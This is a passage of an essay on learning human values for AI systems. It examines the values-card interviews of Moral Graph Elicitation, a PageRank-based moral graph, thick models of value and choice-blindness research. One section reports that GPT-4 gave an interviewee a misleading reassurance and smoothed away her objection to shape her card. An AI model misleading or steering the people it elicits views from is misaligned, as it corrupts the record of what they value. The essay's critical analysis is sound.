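Suppose a rater gives the graceful letter 8 for warmth and 2 for attention to the dead man, and gives the awkward letter 4 and 7. If warmth counts for 70% of the total, the graceful letter wins, 6.2 to 4.9. If the two concepts count equally, the awkward letter wins, 5.5 to 5. She might use the first weighting for a letter to the man's colleague and the second for a letter to his widow. A program trained only on her choice for the colleague couldn't predict that she would choose differently for the widow, but one that had learned her evaluations and weightings could. If she can't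 say which concept matters more, the program can leave the letters unranked.

These scores hide most of the difficulty, because a program can't measure warmth the way it measures length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that to judge whether a reply is helpful, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the reply brings them closer to doing it. A program needs to apply concepts like warmth and helpfulness to new cases, whether or not they can be split into description and evaluation, and decisions alone may not contain enough information to teach them. Language models learn a good deal about evaluative words from text, but in 2024 Zhi-Xuan's group thought they were too weak at combining concepts to serve on their own as models of people.

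Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a way around Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't determine both what someone wants and how she decides. An observer could look for an explanation of her behaviour on which she makes sensible use of limited time and brainpower, rather than the simplest explanation. This would probably exclude the version of Ines who hates the gallery and always heads for what she hates. The observer would still be making a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said observers need. Zhi-Xuan's group accepts this and considers it an advantage, because the assumption treats people as having reasons.

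### Standards for a role

If people construct their preferences from something else, it is unclear why an AI system should aim to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected should instead negotiate standards for the system that suit its social role. A general assistant would have to meet the standards of a good assistant. It wouldn't presume to know what its user wants. It would inform her about hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, and it would let her values change without manipulating them. It might also refuse to help her hurt someone.

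In their view, developers already do something like this, because they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A rater's pick is then evidence of how well the answer meets that standard, even if she would enjoy the other answer more. If most raters overlook a demeaning image, their picks are poor evidence of whether it is harmful. One remedy is to choose raters from the people most exposed to the harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. In the Moon example, this would be like giving extra weight to the 40% who noticed that Collins hadn't walked on the surface.

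This comes close to Murdoch's point, because Zhi-Xuan's group also begins with the concepts through which people see their options and treats the choice as something that comes later. But agreed standards need not be perceptions of anything. Two football clubs might agree that the referee should always come from a third town. Neither club has to see anything good in out-of-town referees, because the rule works as long as both can accept it. Murdoch thought that M could discover what D was really like, and agreement among their relatives wouldn't settle that question.

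The difference may matter less for routine work. Many of an assistant's tasks are like paying a bill, for which Murdoch accepted that ordinary public reasons are enough. But an assistant also has to apply standards to particular cases. To avoid manipulating a grieving user, it has to distinguish encouragement from pressure in that conversation, which requires something like the attention Murdoch described.

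### From an interview to a card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to directly collect people's ways of seeing. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Someone looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with a close friend may want it to be open for business and intimate, but only intimacy has to do with what she cherishes.

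Single words are too vague to capture what an agent perceives as good. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) points out that two people may mean entirely different things by "freedom", and that the word doesn't specify when or how it applies.

The group's method, called Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a message to a chatbot that people disagree about how to answer. In the group's trial, each participant picked one of three messages: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The participant writes what the chatbot should consider in its reply, then answers interview questions from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. If she offers a slogan or a rule, the next question can be about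 what good thing the rule protects. Other questions can be about a time when she lived by the value, or about somebody she admires and what that person would pay attention to.

GPT-4 turns her answers into a values card, which has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. "Attend" here means roughly what a modeller means by taking something into account, but the person must also see attending to it as part of living well. The lists can distinguish values that share a name. One card about honesty is about matching claims to the evidence, another is about how the listener might misunderstand, and a third is about whether the speaker's words feel true to herself.

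Before the participant sees her card, a program checks whether an earlier participant produced a card with the same meaning. If so, she sees the earlier card and says how well it represents her. Otherwise, her own card joins the collection.

A card for M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, might include "signs of warmth behind a blunt remark". That would convey much more than a record of her courtesy to her daughter-in-law, D. But a card is a general policy, and Murdoch was interested in how M saw one particular person. Another woman could follow the same card, look for warmth behind D's remarks and miss it.

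### From cards to a graph

The next step is to judge which cards are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call one card wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser card might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one card to another. In one, someone who valued instilling discipline realises that its purpose was a sense of achievement, and comes to think that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach it. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most readers of a story say the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the old card to the new one, labelled with the context.

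They then rank the cards with PageRank, an algorithm built to rank web pages. Each card passes most of its score along its arrows, so an arrow from a highly ranked card counts for more. Suppose people's views on condolence letters produced three cards. Thirty people judge that comforting the reader is wiser than writing gracefully. Five judge that remembering the dead person is wiser than comforting the reader, and nobody compares remembering the dead person with writing gracefully. The algorithm's usual settings give the following scores.

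| Card | Votes as the wiser card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Write gracefully | 0 | 0.18 |
| Comfort the reader | 30 | 0.34 |
| Remember the dead person | 5 | 0.47 |

The last card wins with only five votes because it also receives most of the score of the card below it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals. The method can bring up a view that few people started with, but it also lets five people outweigh thirty who may never have seen the winning card. This is reasonable only if "wiser than" is transitive, so that remembering the dead person is also wiser than writing gracefully. The researchers say this assumption seems to hold for one step but needs more testing.

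### What the trial found

The trial involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded it, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants typically took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows, with only one small circle, although two of the three questions were politically divisive.

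| Participants who | Share |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their card had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Felt well represented by their card after merging | 95% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| Gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues had two other groups of 300 use Pol.is, a website where people submit comments and vote on each other's. The interviews scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. This is good evidence that people prefer the interviews to voting on comments, but weaker evidence that the cards capture their values, since people might rate a conversation highly just because somebody listened to them.

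The 89% figure comes from showing each participant her own card beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, then asking whether her card's position was fair. An appendix describes the same figure as the share of participants with a less wise card who endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because people can think their side lost a vote fairly without changing their minds.

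The researchers also tested whether the graph identifies expertise. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these conversations. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one card on one question, and most of the participants with relevant experience had produced other cards.

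In another test, participants chose which cards would be wise to apply to their own question. They selected 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of those from the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise to new situations. But cards broad enough to suit almost any situation would produce the same result. The program had also picked cards resembling the participant's own, which may have hidden any difference.

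### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to extend this approach to companies, markets and governments. They worry that people's values get lost between individuals and these larger institutions. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the platform counts daily active users and investors see quarterly revenue. To prevent this, they propose "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value or a norm. They compare this to grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what anyone says.

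Plain text lacks this structure. Suppose a chatbot has instructions to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns the material, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which it should do, because it doesn't specify how helping relates to learning or honesty.

Edelman's group describes four ways to add structure. A model can restrict what values can be about, as the cards do by excluding mere means to an end. It can require that people practise or accept a norm. It can include what a value or norm does for people, such as helping them cooperate. Or it can require that a new value improve on an old one, for example by correcting an error or omission.

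The fourth way suits Murdoch's example. A preference ranking might not distinguish M from Ruth, whose medicine makes her fond of everybody. A thick model could also record that M had judged D partly out of snobbery and that her new view corrects this, but it would have no such correction to record for Ruth.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in their summary as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The five applications they discuss are mostly proposals, and include personal assistants, negotiating agents and markets in which an intermediary pays companies according to how much they improve customers' lives. They cite some working research, such as agents that learn a group's norms from its members' behaviour, but their main worked example is the 2024 trial of values cards.

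Klingefjord's group showed how a version of GPT-4 could look up suitable cards during a conversation, but they hadn't yet trained a model on the graph from that trial and didn't know whether people would prefer such a model. The 2025 paper still lists as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways its users would endorse.

### Whether people know why they choose

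The interviews depend on people being able to report what they attend to. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. An observer would have learned more by recording the order of the pairs than by asking shoppers for their reasons.

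People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

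Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people to fill in a survey and then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When participants went over their answers, 69% missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

If people sometimes defend an opinion they rejected a few minutes earlier, then a participant saying that a card expresses what she cares about is weak evidence that it does. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a card from someone who disagrees with them and counting how many accept it. The merging step in the 2024 trial was a much milder test, because the program only replaced a participant's card with one that seemed to mean the same thing.

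Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can justify an action even if they didn't cause it. An assistant meant to act on what its user can justify can therefore use reasons she thinks of afterwards. The reply is good for that purpose, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how she saw the options before she chose. A rater who makes up a reason for picking the graceful letter shows us what she considers a good reason, but perhaps not what she saw in the letter.

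Klingefjord and colleagues reply instead that people learn what to attend to only by living by a value, so it is hard for them to claim one they have never used. This is plausible for someone like an experienced nurse, who can describe what she looks for in a frightened patient. People also choose faces and stockings quickly and with little thought, whereas M reflected carefully on D. But detail doesn't guarantee accuracy, because some of the people holding the wrong photograph gave detailed reasons too.

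### Who supplies the words

Klingefjord and colleagues print one of the interviews in full. The participant first says that the girl would be committing murder. She later recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She says she was scared, didn't fully consider the outcome, and now looks to the Bible for guidance.

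GPT-4 gives her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", although she hasn't used either word. She replies that the card is exactly right as long as the user is a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 responds that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When she still refuses, it asks her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She agrees, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanks her for submitting her value.

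The researchers present this as a success because the interview moved from an ideological statement to something more personal. But the card leaves out the participant's substantive objection, which is her belief that one religion is true and the others are false. GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading, since the graph is meant to guide a model that other people will use. Some of the agreement in the final graph may therefore come from interviews that removed what people disagreed about.

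Edelman and colleagues warn that AI systems working from plain text can treat suggestions that users merely accepted as proof of what those users value. The same can happen when a chatbot drafts somebody's card. A structured format makes the card easier to inspect, but it doesn't show whether the user or the chatbot came up with the wording.

This also makes it hard to be fair to people who aren't articulate. Someone may be very good at noticing when a friend is upset but unable to explain how she does it. The interviewer can help by asking about a person she admires, and GPT-4 can write the card for her. But the more help she needs, the more of the card comes from GPT-4. She may also just accept a draft that isn't quite right, which a more fluent participant could correct.

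GPT-4's influence may be even greater in the stories, because it writes them to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could presumably write an equally good story in which a parent realises that curiosity fades without discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest using real people's stories. They could also show half the participants a story supporting the opposite change. If most people in both groups approved of the change they read about, the arrows would mainly reflect how persuasive GPT-4 is.

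A participant who says that one card is wiser than another is still making a choice, and the researchers compute a score for each card from these choices, much as developers compute scores from raters' picks. She may have missed something in a card or be using "wiser" in her own sense. Proponents can answer that the definition and the stories narrow the question to whether the new card clarifies or balances the old one. The options are also ways of seeing, so the record contains information that a pick between two letters lacks. This is an improvement, but researchers still have to interpret what people choose.

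### When talk is cheap

Economists have traditionally preferred choices partly because people can say things without giving anything up. A commuter can say that he cares deeply about people in distress even if he doesn't. If he misses his train to help one, he has given something up, and we have more reason to believe him. A participant in an interview can likewise claim to attend to whatever she thinks a good person would. If people knew that their cards would shape a chatbot used by millions, some would have a reason to exaggerate. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that their method resists ideological pressure on well-meaning participants, and leave malicious ones to other measures.

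The objection is a good reason not to rely on interviews alone. But it also applies to pairwise comparisons, because a rater usually loses nothing by picking the worse condolence letter. And a choice that requires a sacrifice mainly shows how much somebody wants something, given how she sees the situation. Nora gave up nothing by walking past the man at the station, but even if stopping or walking on had required a sacrifice, her choice wouldn't have shown that she hadn't noticed his need.

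A better approach is to test what people say against what they do. Suppose Leo says he wants to visit his father because he sees him as a frightened man rather than a bully. If he is right about himself, evidence that his father was never frightened should weaken his wish to visit, while news about the train fare should matter much less. If the fare matters more, we should doubt his account. We can use his account to decide which circumstances to vary, and his choices to check it in a way an interview can't, without treating either as infallible.

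### Beliefs about value and value itself

Even if the interviews worked perfectly and every card stated exactly what somebody attends to and believes is important, the system would still have learned only what people believe about value, and those beliefs could be wrong. Gabriel's objection to learning ethics from people's choices also covers their existing beliefs, so it applies to values cards.

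Klingefjord and colleagues quote Iason Gabriel's definition of values as facts about what is good or bad and what we ought to promote. But Gabriel describes a system aligned with values as one that does what it morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society", so the system follows somebody's beliefs about those facts. It can't be aligned with value independently of people's beliefs, because somebody has to choose the data, the principles or the moral expert it learns from.

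A realist like Murdoch can accept this. Realists about value hold that what is good doesn't depend on what we think, but they can accept that we need to think or perceive to know it. A mapmaker who has never visited a coast relies on surveyors' reports, but whether the map is right still depends on the coast. Similarly, M's new opinion of D is a belief, and Murdoch thought it could be true.

Murdoch would have to reject the further claim that a view is correct because people endorse it. Gabriel doesn't need that claim. He says the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than identify the true ones, because he worries that some people will impose their values on others. A realist can share this worry. She may be convinced that the participant in the printed interview is wrong about other religions and still think it unfair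 to let one company decide such questions for everyone.

The moral graph needs more than fairness if its arrows are supposed to show gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues appeal to no ultimate standard. They count a change as moral learning if the people judging it think the new value clarifies or balances the old one. They hope that future AI systems will add new values and arrows, which people could then check in the same way. But if everyone taking part were as snobbish as M was at first, they might agree that M would be wiser to attend to D's accent than to D's warmth. The graph would then have an arrow towards attending to the accent, and Murdoch would say that they all needed to look at D again.
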